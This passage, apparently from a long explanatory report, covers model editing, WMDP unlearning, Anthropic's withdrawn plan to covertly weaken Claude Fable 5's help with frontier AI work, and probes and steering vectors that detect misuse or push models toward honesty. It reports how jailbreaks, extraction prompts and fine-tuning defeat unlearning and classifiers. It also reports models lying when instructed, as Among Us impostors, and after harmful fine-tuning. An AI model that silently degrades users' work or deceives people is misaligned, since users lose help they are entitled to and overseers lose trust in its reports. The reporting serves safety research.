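Suppose Apple appoints a new chief executive. ROME first computes Apple's key, k\*, by averaging over texts that end in "Apple". It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model name the new person without changing how it completes "Apple is a". Finally, it changes the matrix:

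Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the new fact is in place. The added part is a rank-one matrix, like the one that makes an ablation permanent. For any other subject, with key k, the output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*]

The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. In the simplest case, C has no effect. If Apple's key is then (2, 1), a company with the key (1, −2) has no overlap with Apple, and its facts don't change. A company with the key (1, −1) has an overlap of 1/5, so a fifth of the change meant for Apple also reaches that company. One such leak may have no noticeable effect, but leaks from thousands of edits can add up.

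Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, dealt with this by computing many edits together. Their method, MEMIT, spreads the changes over several layers, six of them in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The change to each layer's matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts, R contains the differences between the wanted values and the current ones, and C₀ represents what the layer already stores. Because K₁ covers every edit, the calculation can account for overlaps between them, which ROME can't do when it makes edits one at a time. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 27.0% before the edits, 26.6% after MEMIT and 0.9% after ROME.

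### Connected facts and repeated edits

If an edit changes who a model names as Apple's chief executive, the model's output should also reflect that the new person runs Apple and that the previous one has left. The editing formula doesn't make these related changes. "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits, because they have different subjects and therefore different keys.

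*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures how often connected facts change to match an edit, including reversed statements and other names for the same thing. It compares editing with SCR, which retrieves the relevant new fact from a store of text and puts it in the prompt. It also tests AlphaEdit, a newer editing method meant to protect existing knowledge. The table shows accuracy in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek.

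| | Edited fact, one edit | Connected facts, one edit | Edited facts, many edits | Connected facts, many edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 3% | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| ROME | 36% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% | 9% | 46% | 8% |
| SCR (retrieval) | 85% | 42% | 90% | 45% |

Retrieval did best throughout, but even with the new fact in the prompt, the model got most of the connected facts wrong. ROME's scores are far below those in the original paper, partly because Ren and colleagues had the models write their own answers and judged them by meaning. In reasoning models, an edit could also produce the right next word, but the model's written reasoning would then return to the old fact.

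Repeated edits also damaged abilities unrelated to the edited facts. In 2024, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* reported that ROME and MEMIT edits, made one at a time, disturbed other facts and gradually erased earlier edits. In Ren and colleagues' tests, 100 ROME edits reduced accuracy on mathematics problems almost to zero, while AlphaEdit did little harm.

Ren and colleagues think the damage comes from directions in which a model's activations normally vary very little. They measure the disturbance in each direction as

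relative change = |c| / s

where c is the change the edit causes and s is the usual size of activations in that direction. A change of 0.1 is trivial where activations are usually around 10, but where they are usually around 0.01 it is ten times the normal signal. Larger relative changes went with worse editing results for several methods. This is only a correlation, and the researchers themselves call their theory a hypothesis.

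General tests can miss the damage from editing altogether. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B using a cautious form of fine-tuning. The model's MMLU score stayed at 62.75%. Anand also tested it on questions about unedited facts, supplying a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one for each question. Accuracy on these fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. Editing with MEMIT instead reduced accuracy to 45.4%. This is a harsh test because every question comes with conflicting documents, but the result matters to companies that hope to combine editing with retrieval, since the edits may make the model worse at using what it retrieves.

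Anand also found that after 1,000 edits, three of five combinations of model and method scored no better than guessing on MMLU, although the edits themselves still scored 100%. A developer who tested only the edited facts would have missed the damage.

Companies publish little about how they keep the facts in their products current, but these results give them good reason to use retrieval. A company can correct a document without changing the model, and the document, like a prompt, still works with a new model. An edited model responds faster, because retrieval adds a search and lengthens the prompt. For larger changes, a company can retrain the model, as it will eventually do anyway. Editing a few important facts might still be reasonable for a model that has to run quickly and offline.

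### Removing a field of knowledge

Unlearning removes particular knowledge from a trained model, while refusals, a separate safeguard, leave that knowledge in place. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures unlearning with 3,668 published multiple-choice questions on topics close to weapons development. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *ICCU* (2026) breaks the set down into 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%.

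The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge because publishing truly dangerous ones would help attackers. The researchers chose knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or is part of the hazardous knowledge, and had experts remove anything too sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private set. Models scored about the same on the private and public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which supports using the public questions as a proxy. A high score doesn't mean a model could help build a weapon, since that also takes reasoning and practical skill.

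The same paper introduced an unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). Where ROME replaces one value with another, RMU makes the activations on hazardous text useless to later layers. It picks a random direction u, multiplies it by a large number c, and trains the model to move its activations on hazardous text towards that point. A second term keeps activations on ordinary text where they were:

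L = mean over hazardous text of ‖h' − cu‖² + β × mean over ordinary text of ‖h' − h‖²

Here h is a token's original activation and h' is its activation in the model under training. The vertical bars denote length, and β sets how strongly the training protects ordinary text. Suppose the activations (2, 5, 1) and (4, 1, 7) from the first example now represent two different viruses. If cu is (6, 0, 8), their squared distances from it are 90 and 6, and training reduces both. If both activations reached (6, 0, 8), later layers could no longer distinguish the viruses.

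RMU cut the accuracy of the language model Yi-34B on the benchmark's biology questions from 75.3% to 30.7% and on its cybersecurity questions from 49.7% to 29.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. Probes trained on the altered model's activations did only slightly better than guessing, and an automated jailbreak failed on the two prompts the researchers tried. However, RMU also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security from a smaller model. The researchers did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefits would outweigh the loss of general ability.

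### Is the knowledge gone or hidden?

A score close to guessing doesn't show that a model has lost the knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reduced Zephyr-7B's score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5% by steering the model at run time, while its MMLU score fell by less than one point. The cybersecurity score was slightly lower than RMU achieved on the same model, but the weights hadn't changed, so the knowledge was still there. Papers on new methods still use this measure, including *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), published in November.

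Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) added two harder tests in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. For the first, they tried several prompting methods to extract the knowledge and reported the most successful. For the second, they wrote 100 safe questions for each field on topics very close to the hazardous ones. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy in biology. ELM is a concept-erasure method, and the last three rows are other forms of unlearning by further training.

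| | Hazardous questions, asked directly | Hazardous questions, worst case | MMLU | Safe questions on nearby topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69% | – | 60% | 100% |
| RMU | 25% | 28% | 40% | 26% |
| ELM | 33% | 49% | 54% | 48% |
| NPO | 29% | 54% | 49% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26% | 60% | 37% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27% | 62% | 54% | 38% |

RMU and SimNPO look almost equally good when the models are asked directly. In the worst case, SimNPO's score rises most of the way back to the original, so it had mainly hidden the knowledge. RMU held up far better, but the altered model had also lost a third of its MMLU score, which makes it hard to separate forgetting from general damage. Zephyr-7B is a fairer test of RMU because MMLU barely moved there. The worst-case score was 36%, but accuracy on the safe questions fell from 98% to 47%, so a vaccine researcher would have lost a good deal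 of legitimate help.

Ordinary conversation can also bring knowledge back. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, found that models often recovered apparently forgotten knowledge when users asked them to correct themselves or continued a dialogue. Stronger unlearning appeared to prevent this, but often it had made the model rigid rather than removing the knowledge.

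Unlearning is weakest when someone has the model's weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing protections. In their tests, even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly eroded the protection from circuit breaking, a method related to RMU. Most current unlearning is therefore closer to strong suppression than to removal. It can still help a company that keeps its weights private, because outsiders can only send prompts, but it is weak protection for a model that anyone can download.

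After an edit changes who a model names as Apple's chief executive, the model can still give the old fact when asked which company the former chief executive runs. A product's user then gets an outdated answer. A similar gap after unlearning would be more serious, because an attacker needs to find it only once to get the hazardous knowledge.

### Leaving the material out of training

Developers can avoid much of this by keeping the material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. They used a keyword list to flag documents, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of these so that useful biology could stay. The stronger filter, which used only the keyword list, removed about 8% of the main training documents. Filtering took less than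 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. Training on harmless data didn't restore the knowledge either. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology questions, so the researchers made the test stricter by dropping questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

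Filtering can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two methods complement each other, but no defence withstood a combination of attacks. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer who discovers a danger afterwards must retrain from scratch or fall back on unlearning.

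More precise filters can preserve more useful knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small for a direct test. The largest token-filtered model was so poor at medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with about 1/7,000 of the training computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for models larger than those tested. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

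Every data filter makes mistakes, and a few missed documents may teach the model what the developer wanted to keep out. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) therefore trains the model to store unwanted knowledge in a reserved group of weights, then sets those weights to zero. In a test of removing biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, this method preserved more of the other knowledge than filtering did for the same amount of forgetting. Knowledge from unlabelled biology text also tended to end up in the reserved weights, so labelling errors did less harm.

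Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers include basic data filtering in their safety work, although O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details. The effect can be modest. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that the model differs from its predecessor mainly in the later stages of training, so this was not a test of filtering from the start, and the filter would not have removed anything the base model already knew. The predecessor had scored 33% on the same test, so the released model was much more capable at hacking even after the filtering.

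## The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic left Claude Fable 5's dangerous abilities in place and added safeguards, whereas Moonshot removed some dangerous material from its training data before releasing a model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic named steering vectors as one way it might enforce one of Fable 5's restrictions. It planned not to tell users when it did so, but dropped that plan within two days.

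### What Anthropic first announced

Most of Fable 5's restrictions were visible. When a user asked about certain subjects in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), puts the rate of these switches at less than 5% of sessions and acknowledges that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

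Anthropic treated "frontier LLM development" differently. The term covers building the most advanced language models, including work on AI chips and on the systems that spread training across many machines. Anthropic announced the different treatment on page 13 of the 319-page system card, which describes the model's safety tests. Anthropic soon rewrote the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* both quote the original.

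Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic planned to weaken the answers through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the last of which trains only a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

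Anthropic's main reason was that strong models can speed up AI development, including at companies with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. It also noted that its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models. A technical safeguard would restrain the people most willing to break those terms.

### Objections to a hidden restriction

Many of the objections concerned the secrecy. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for biology. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies to slow down research that conflicts with its maker's goals.

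*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several other objections. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the plan "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, worried about people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. If Anthropic's estimate was right, the safeguard would have affected few of them. But a researcher whose training code ran badly couldn't have checked whether the cause was an ordinary error or the safeguard.

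Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic's lead would grow. According to Fortune (2026), he proposed instead that the leading company promise not to use its top model for frontier research, while others could use it freely. That would slow the leader, but only until another company used the model to catch up.

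Secrecy would also have made Fable 5 harder to study. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics worried about academics who benchmark models. Someone measuring Fable 5's skill at AI research could have tested the weakened version without knowing it. In the system card, Anthropic (2026) lists undermining research at other large AI developers as one way a misaligned model might cause harm. A developer who noticed subtly bad answers would have had trouble telling such sabotage from a safeguard working as intended.

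### The reversal and what it cost

Anthropic announced the change late on June 10, and the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) dates the revised text to June 11. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune. Flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Software that calls the model directly gets a refusal that states the reason.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. People can keep testing a visible safeguard to find a way around it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. According to Anthropic, a hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests, which let the company release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

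Hiding a safeguard gives the developer a real advantage. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguard. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An attacker can see which attempt succeeded if the safeguard is visible, but must work out which of the ten answers to trust if it is hidden. To make a visible safeguard equally hard to beat, the developer has to catch more of the rewordings, and will probably block more harmless requests that resemble them. Secrecy helps less when the attacker can easily check the answers, as a rival laboratory can by running the code it receives or comparing it with another model's.

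A visible safeguard can catch many harmless requests, as Anthropic's other filters did. According to Understanding AI, the question "What is protein?" was enough to send a user to Opus 4.8 the day after the release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced its biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. When Anthropic made the AI-development safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives there too.

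The restriction itself is still in place. Anthropic's help page, which covers models up to Fable 5.2, lists blocks on distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design and low-level code for certain non-standard chips.

### What nobody outside Anthropic knows about the steering

Anthropic gave steering vectors as an example of a possible method, which doesn't establish that it ever used them on a customer's request. The safeguard may have relied entirely on altered prompts or fine-tuning. There are no published measurements of how much worse any of these methods made the answers, and the 0.03% estimate covers only how often the safeguard would act.

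The safeguard was supposed to leave nearly all traffic unaffected, so something had to recognise the relevant requests first, and any steering was presumably applied only to those. A request that the detector missed would have received Fable 5's full help.

The off-target effects are also unknown. In the experiments on refusals, vectors with no obvious connection to safety made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and a vector that made Fable 5 worse at designing training systems might have done the same. Anthropic had at least considered the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards, because the changelog records that it removed a footnote on the subject.

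The visible fallback is much easier to assess than steering. Anthropic had already tested and released Opus 4.8, and a request sent to it can get no more help than Opus 4.8 can provide. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 with its classifiers performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Steering Fable 5 leaves the stronger model running, and its remaining ability would depend on how well the vector worked.

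### Was it a safety measure or a commercial restriction?

The safeguard had both a safety motive and a commercial one, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more. In a February 2026 risk report, four months before the release, Anthropic had described its concern about speeding up other developers. But the same restriction protects its business. Fortune reports that Anthropic still downgrades some requests partly because its terms ban building competing models. Spokes Wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's instructions for developers, describes the relevant refusal category as the development of competing models, which the company's commercial terms restrict.

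If the concern is developers with poor safeguards, a rule based only on safety could exempt developers with good ones. Anthropic planned a similar exception in biology, where vetted researchers could get access to Mythos 5, but its revised description of the AI-development safeguard mentions none. However, a company interested only in blocking competition might have restricted much more than frontier work, which Anthropic distinguishes from the vast majority of AI development and research.

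Anthropic's own tests give the safety argument moderate support. The company concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. But a model can fall well short of these high thresholds and still give a rival valuable help.

Whatever the motive, the steering would have differed from the product uses described earlier, in which customers choose a tone or topic and want the vector to work. This vector would have withheld something customers wanted, so it would have needed to resist attempts to get around it, much like a safeguard against weapons.

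### Probes that already screen requests

Anthropic and Google have published far more about their probes, which only read activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that watches conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations as it writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second model, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the conversation. The system then combines the two scores:

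final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × second model's score

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic for a month in a shadow deployment. At the measured rates, the probe would send about 55,000 of every million requests to the second model, and the system would refuse about 500. The probe can raise about 110 alarms for every refusal because most alarms require only a little extra computing.

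Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole conversation, while the probe has to score the text as it appears, and many harmful answers begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't raise an alarm. During training, they weight each average, z, in proportion to eᶻ. With two averages of −3 and 3, the first gets about 0.25% of the weight and the second 99.75%. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening of a harmful answer a low score with almost no penalty.

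The researchers compared the system with three others that had no probe. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
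| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the system with the probe uses about a fortieth as much computation as the single classifier. It also refuses few requests, though slightly more than either of the two newer systems without a probe. The evidence on security is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on some 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. Because this is a single success, the true rate could be as high as 0.024 per 1,000 attempts at the 95% confidence level, which is higher than the older system's measured rate. None of the attackers found a method that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the paid testing programme found such methods against the two-classifier system after its paid testers had found none.

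Google's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are difficult to separate from ordinary security work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of these probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe the researchers selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

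| | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions that resemble attacks | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short, direct requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests that build over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
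| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests another model disguised in a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages over every token. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 50 harmful tokens that score 10 each, and the rest score −1. The average is almost exactly −1. The selected probe instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, which here would be 10.

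Running the selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running Gemini as a classifier. Using the probe but sending requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash when the probe's result was uncertain, about 8% of the time, gave fewer errors overall than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. Neither method is close to secure, since the selected probe missed more than two-fifths of disguised requests. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

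### Why reading has been easier to deploy than steering

Low cost explains why companies prefer probes to separate classifiers. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer needs

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many. But adding a steering vector also takes little compute, so the advantage over steering must be something other than compute savings.

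One advantage is that a probe's mistakes need not affect the answer. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is a cyberattack. In a million requests, the selected probe would catch about 914 of the 1,000 attacks and wrongly flag about 7,000 ordinary requests, based on its error rates for short requests. If every flag triggered hidden steering, seven or eight innocent users would get worse answers for each attacker caught. A second classifier can clear many of those users before the system changes their answers.

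A developer can also measure a probe's errors before relying on it. Anthropic used a shadow deployment to measure the refusal rate on real traffic, and a developer can use labelled examples to find what a probe misses. Steering changes the answer itself, so the developer has to generate steered answers and check for other changes, such as in refusals or factual accuracy. Detection is also easier than steering, as the AxBench results showed.

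Developers can improve a detector without changing the model it protects. After a report from Amazon described a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Users again see a notice when it blocks a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six Claude models with classifiers that can decline a request, and a refusal can name the policy area. A customer can then rephrase a harmless request or try another model, but wouldn't know to do so if the safeguard were a hidden vector.

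Anthropic does steer models in its own safety tests, where no customer depends on the answers. Steering may be more useful in a product when the problem is the model's own conduct. The probes in these two systems detect dangerous requests from users, and refusing such a request or sending it to a weaker model is a reasonable response. But if a model tends to mislead people who ask ordinary questions, refusing those questions would make it useless, so the developer needs to make its answers more honest.

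## Steering a model towards honesty

A model can give a wrong answer honestly if it learned the wrong fact. Researchers call a model dishonest when it asserts something that conflicts with its own beliefs, which they infer from its other answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured honesty and accuracy separately and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) makes the strongest published case for using steering to make a model more honest. The researchers built one honesty direction from a small set of lies the model was instructed to tell, then tested it on other kinds of dishonesty. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B and repeated many of the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B.

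### Finding the direction and the boundary

The researchers wrote 50 scenarios, each with a user's message and two system prompts, one calling for honesty and the other for deception. The model wrote its own answer under each prompt. The researchers then averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens in each answer.

Instead of subtracting one set of averages from the other, they trained a probe by logistic regression. This finds weights w and an offset b that best separate the honest activations from the dishonest ones:

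probability that h is honest = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

When w·h + b is zero, the probability is exactly one half. Dividing w by its length gives the honesty direction, v̂, and the same division turns the offset into a boundary on that direction:

m = −b / ‖w‖

The probe classifies a token as dishonest if its reading, r = v̂·h, is below the boundary m. For Llama, v̂ was almost the same direction as the averaged difference, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.94. The probe's main advantage is that it also supplies the boundary, which the software uses to select the tokens it steers.

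### Three rules for using it

The researchers compared three steering rules. The uniform rule is ordinary steering of every token:

h' = h + αv

Here v is v̂ multiplied by the gap between the average honest and dishonest readings. The other two rules are forms of gated steering and act only when r is below m. The target rule moves the token to a fixed reading, s:

h' = h + (s − r)v̂, where s = μ + ασ

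μ is the average reading of the honest answers and σ is their standard deviation. The mirror rule reflects the token across the boundary, so the size of the push depends on how far below the boundary the token started:

h' = h + 2α(m − r)v̂

Suppose the direction from the formality example, (0.6, 0, 0.8), now stands for honesty. Honest answers have an average reading of 7 with a standard deviation of 2, dishonest answers average 1, and the boundary is 4. The activation h = (2, 5, 1) has a reading of 2, so it counts as dishonest. With α = 1, the rules do the following:

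- The uniform rule adds 6v̂, giving (5.6, 5, 5.8) and a reading of 8.
- The target is 7 + 2 = 9, so the target rule adds 7v̂, giving (6.2, 5, 6.6) and a reading of 9.
- The mirror rule adds 2 × (4 − 2) = 4 times v̂, giving (4.4, 5, 4.2) and a reading of 6.

The rules differ more on tokens that need little or no correction:

| Reading before steering | Uniform rule | Target rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|
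| 2 (clearly dishonest) | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| 3.9 (just below the boundary) | 9.9 | 9 | 4.1 |
| 8 (honest) | 14 | 8 | 8 |

The target rule moves a token at 3.9 a lot, while the mirror rule barely moves it. This difference mattered a great deal in Llama.

The gated rules were also stronger in practice than their names suggest. The best setting for the target rule was α = 36, which puts the target 36 standard deviations above the average honest answer. The mirror rule used α = 4, which moves a token from below the boundary to seven times as far above it, so the reading of 2 would become 18. These were strong interventions, even though single tokens vary more than the whole-answer averages used to calculate σ.

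### Honesty is harder to restore than compassion

In their first test, the researchers gave Llama a system prompt that told it to deceive, and a judge model scored its honesty from 0 to 100. They ran the same test for compassion, with a system prompt telling it to be dismissive of people in distress. A company might want compassion in a customer service agent, so the two tests allow an unusually direct comparison of a product use and a safety use. The table shows each rule at its best setting.

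| | Honesty score | Compassion score |
|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt | 93 | 81 |
| Harmful system prompt | 24 | 25 |
| Harmful prompt, uniform rule | 75 | 78 |
| Harmful prompt, target rule | 77 | 75 |
| Harmful prompt, mirror rule | 62 | 71 |

The mirror rule recovered 82% of the lost compassion but only 55% of the lost honesty. A likely reason is that the model's compassionate and dismissive activations hardly overlap, while its honest and dishonest ones partly overlap. A company that has steered its chatbot's tone can't assume that steering it towards honesty will be as easy.

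The honesty gains lasted through longer conversations. In 20 scenarios, the model played someone responsible for a failure, such as publishing a live password key, and a simulated user questioned it over five turns. All three rules kept the model honest and coherent, although it repeated itself most under the uniform rule.

### Results on new kinds of dishonesty

The researchers then used the same honesty vector in situations it was not built from. These are the main results for Llama, with two measures of the cost at the bottom:

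| | Unsteered | Target rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers on MASK | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Games of Among Us won by the crewmates | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Honest answers on MASK after harmful fine-tuning | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Misaligned replies after harmful fine-tuning | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |
| Win rate against the unsteered model on ordinary requests | 50% | about 9% | about 42% |
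| General knowledge (MMLU) | 82.2% | 65.8% | 78.9% |

MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its six kinds of scenario include disinformation, statistics and doubling down on a lie. Steering cut the share of dishonest answers by up to about 60%, a large effect for a single vector. Honesty also rose in Qwen, from 63.2% to between 76% and 79%. But nearly a fifth of Llama's answers were still dishonest under the target rule, and about a quarter under the mirror rule. The gains were smaller on scenarios less like the ones used to build the vector.

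The best honesty scores also came with much worse answers to ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval, a judge compares these answers with the unsteered model's, so a 50% win rate means they are equally good. The target rule won only about 9% of the time, no better than the uniform rule. In Llama, the activations for ordinary answers lie near or just below the honesty boundary, like the token at 3.9, so the target rule pushed them far from where they should have been. The mirror rule did much less damage. In Qwen the problem did not appear, and the target rule lowered the MMLU score by only about 0.6 points.

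The researchers are about 80% confident that gating substantially reduces the damage from steering. The mirror rule's results support this, but a developer would have to test the target rule on each model and trait before trusting it. For Llama, the mirror rule's figures better indicate what an honest and still useful model would achieve.

### Among Us

Researchers have adapted Among Us, a game of hidden roles, into text for language models. In the version that *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes, crewmates win by finishing their tasks or identifying the impostors, who try to eliminate the crewmates without being caught. Between rounds, the players discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. An impostor therefore has a reason to lie even if nobody has told it to.

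The researchers steered only the two impostors. The crewmates' share of wins rose from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, who created this version of the game, had earlier found steering ineffective in it.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* attributes the change to honesty on the grounds that the two gated rules cause no measurable loss of ability. But in the paper's own tests, the target rule lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the extra crewmate wins may have come from impostors that simply played badly. The 80% result is more convincing because the mirror rule left the model's abilities mostly intact. Crewmates also won far more often with Qwen, whose abilities neither gated rule harmed much.

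A similar game produced the opposite result with the same Llama model. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), the model had to hide its faction, and the researchers tried to stop it from lying by turning down sparse autoencoder features whose labels mentioned deception, including one for "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Even with these features turned down as far as the software allowed, the model still claimed to be a Snail when it was the Slugmaster. This shows that a developer can't find an effective honesty control just by searching for features with the right label. It doesn't refute the Among Us result, since the two studies used different directions and strengths.

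### A vector that outlives further training

The researchers tested whether an honesty vector also works on later versions of a model. They fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which caused emergent misalignment. The share of misaligned replies rose from zero to 40.7%, and honesty on MASK fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then steered the fine-tuned model with the vector from the original model.

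The vector still raised honesty to 79.4% with the target rule, well above its level before the damaging fine-tuning. This is limited evidence that steering repairs misalignment, because the fine-tuning had lowered honesty by only about ten points, and steering brought the damaged model almost to the level of the steered original, 81.2%. The vector was probably suppressing the same instructed lies as before. On the more general measure, at least a fifth of the replies were still misaligned.

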